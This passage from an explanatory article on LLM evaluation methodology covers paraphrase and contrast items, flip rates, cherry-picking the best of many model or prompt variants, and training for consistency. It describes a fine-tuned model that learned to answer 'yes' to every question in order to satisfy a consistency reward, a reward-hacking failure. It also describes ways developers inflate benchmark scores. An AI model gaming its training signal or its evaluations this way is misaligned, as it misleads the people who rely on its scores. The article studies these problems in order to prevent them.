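| cfprompt | Compares the effect of an edit with that of a harmless one, and tests whether the difference is significant | Choosing a suitable baseline, checking the paraphrases, and deciding whether the model ought to respond to the edit |
| Brittlebench | Applies typos, padding, added text or paraphrases to any text benchmark in the harness | Choosing the kind and amount of change, checking the altered items, and adding repeats |

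Deciding whether a change in the prompt should change a model's answer takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a patient's gender matters for only some diagnoses.

Brittlebench's results depend heavily on its settings. When Romanou and colleagues applied two changes to MMLU questions, one after the other, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell by up to about 45%. Reversing the order of the changes could give a substantially different result. Readers therefore need to know the settings as well as the name of the tool.

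### Models that always give the same answer

Paraphrases alone can't expose a model that answers "yes" to everything, because a model is supposed to give every paraphrase of a question the same answer. Researchers also need contrast items, which change the facts so that the correct answer changes. In the lorry question, they could reduce the gravel from 3 tonnes to 1. The loaded lorry would then weigh 19 tonnes, which is within the limit.

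Let F be the share of paraphrase pairs that get different answers, and C the share of contrast pairs that do. If a model ignores the question and answers "yes" with probability q, any two of its answers differ with probability 2q(1 − q), so F and C are equal.

| Model | F | C | C − F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
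| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always answers correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first and last models would tie if ranked by flip rate alone. The difference C − F separates them, but a model that always gave the wrong answer would also score 1, so studies should report accuracy too.

Researchers can write contrast items even for questions with no right answer. In the disease problem, they could write one version in which the certain programme saves all 600 people and another in which it saves only one. A model that chooses the certain programme in both versions probably isn't basing its choice on the outcomes, even if its answers are stable.

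Stable answers can also be bad. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that a model would count as robust on their index if it consistently gave harmful advice.

### Choosing the best result

Developers can raise a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. According to Messing, Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that 27 private variants of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the top score was published. If K variants are equally good and their scores differ only because of noise with standard deviation σ, the best score will on average be too high by

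E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, the first factor is about 2.0.

Messing used 4,676 Arena matches to estimate this gain for human voters and for judge models that replace them. The gains are in points on the Elo rating scale, where a 41-point lead means winning about 56% of matches.

| Who scores the matches | Gain in these matches (median of 163 per model) | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
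|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

The projected gain stays at 41 points in the second row because more matches average out differences between voters, but not the quirks of a single judge and prompt. These prompts are instructions to judges, so the figures don't measure the effect of rewording users' questions. The 27 variants may also have differed in quality, in which case some of the winner's lead was real.

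The same formula applies to question templates. In the earlier example with a phrasing variance of 0.002, the standard deviation between templates is 4.5 percentage points. A developer who tries ten templates and publishes the best result can expect it to be about 7 points above the average across templates.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust prompts on one part of the data, typically 70% to 80% of the items, and report results on the rest. This prevents them from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the questions they report on. But it doesn't remove the 7-point gain, because a template that makes every question easier will make the remaining questions easier too. The result is accurate for that template but misleading if the developer presents it as the model's general score.

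Developers can make a model look less sensitive by choosing mild rewordings, such as paraphrases instead of typos. Researchers who use models to label text can manipulate their results in a similar way. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

The best protection against gaming is to fix the phrasing set, the formula and the number of repeats before testing begins, and to publish that plan. The network's guidance recommends this practice, known as preregistration.

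### Training a model to score well

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, one of the models in their earlier X-ray study, on 500 pairs of paraphrased yes/no questions. At first they rewarded the model only for assigning the same answer probabilities to both wordings. It learned to answer "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

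They then added a penalty for wrong answers. If p and q are the model's probabilities for the two wordings and y is the right answer, training minimises

½[KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p)] − ln p(y) − ln q(y).

The part in brackets is zero for a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 whatever the question. But whenever the right answer is "no", the last two terms together add a penalty of 9.2, so always answering "yes" no longer gives a good score.

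| Test questions | Flip rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 158 about X-rays from Boston | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| 250 about X-rays from Spain | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

Accuracy on the Boston questions fell by only three answers, which was not statistically significant. But if we treat the two results as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −10 to +6 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a substantial loss.

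Training seems to have done more than improve one score, because the model also became more consistent on the Spanish X-rays, which weren't in the training data. But the improvement was smaller there, and both sets of questions come from the same benchmark. A stricter test would use paraphrases written by other people or another model.

The 14.6% may also overstate the original problem. Sadanandan and Behzadan report a flip rate of 0.16% for ordinary pairs in the benchmark, and they say they selected evaluation pairs on which the model was close to a tie. Almost any change to a model can stop such close answers from flipping, so a comparison with training that didn't target consistency would have been useful.

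### Public and private phrasing sets

If evaluators publish their set of phrasings, other researchers can repeat the study and find faulty paraphrases, but developers can also train on the set. Keeping it private makes that harder, but readers then have to trust the evaluators' judgement that the phrasings are equivalent.

A new NIST testing programme will grade models on data that only the programme holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that this should keep models from being exposed to the test in advance. The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text.

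However, secret test questions may not stay secret. Anyone who tests a model through its provider's service sends the provider a copy of the questions, and providers differ in how long they keep them.

It is probably best to combine the two by checking a large set of items, publishing a random half with all their paraphrases, and keeping the other half private. A model that hasn't trained on either half should have about the same flip rate on both. If a later model flips on 10% of 500 public items and 15% of 500 private ones, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which suggests that the model has trained on the public half. It wouldn't prove that the developer intended this, because public text can end up in training data by accident.

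### Model changes and what to record

Results can also change because the model has changed. According to the network's guidance, two providers may run the same model differently; for example, one may store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. A provider can also change its setup without telling users, and the change may not show up in average scores. Huang's results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted between June and August under the same model name, which shows that such changes can affect a measure of wording effects.

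An unannounced change to a model can look like a framing effect. Suppose researchers run every survival wording on Monday and every mortality wording on Tuesday, and the provider updates the model overnight. Any difference the update makes will appear to come from the wording. Running the wordings in random order avoids this, and repeating a few fixed prompts throughout the study helps detect the change.

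The network recommends keeping most of the records below. Dates and full wordings are particularly important in a study of phrasing.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider, and date and time of each run | One model name can cover several versions or setups |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and other settings | Each can change how often answers vary |
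| Every prompt in full, including general instructions and templates | Small differences in wording are what the study measures |
| Raw replies from the model and from any judge | Others can check the coding or apply a different scheme |
| Version of the code | A corrected program may code the same replies differently |
| Prompts and settings that the researchers tried and rejected | Readers can see how many attempts came before the published result |

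Raw replies are the hardest of these to replace, because nobody can generate them again once a provider withdraws the model.
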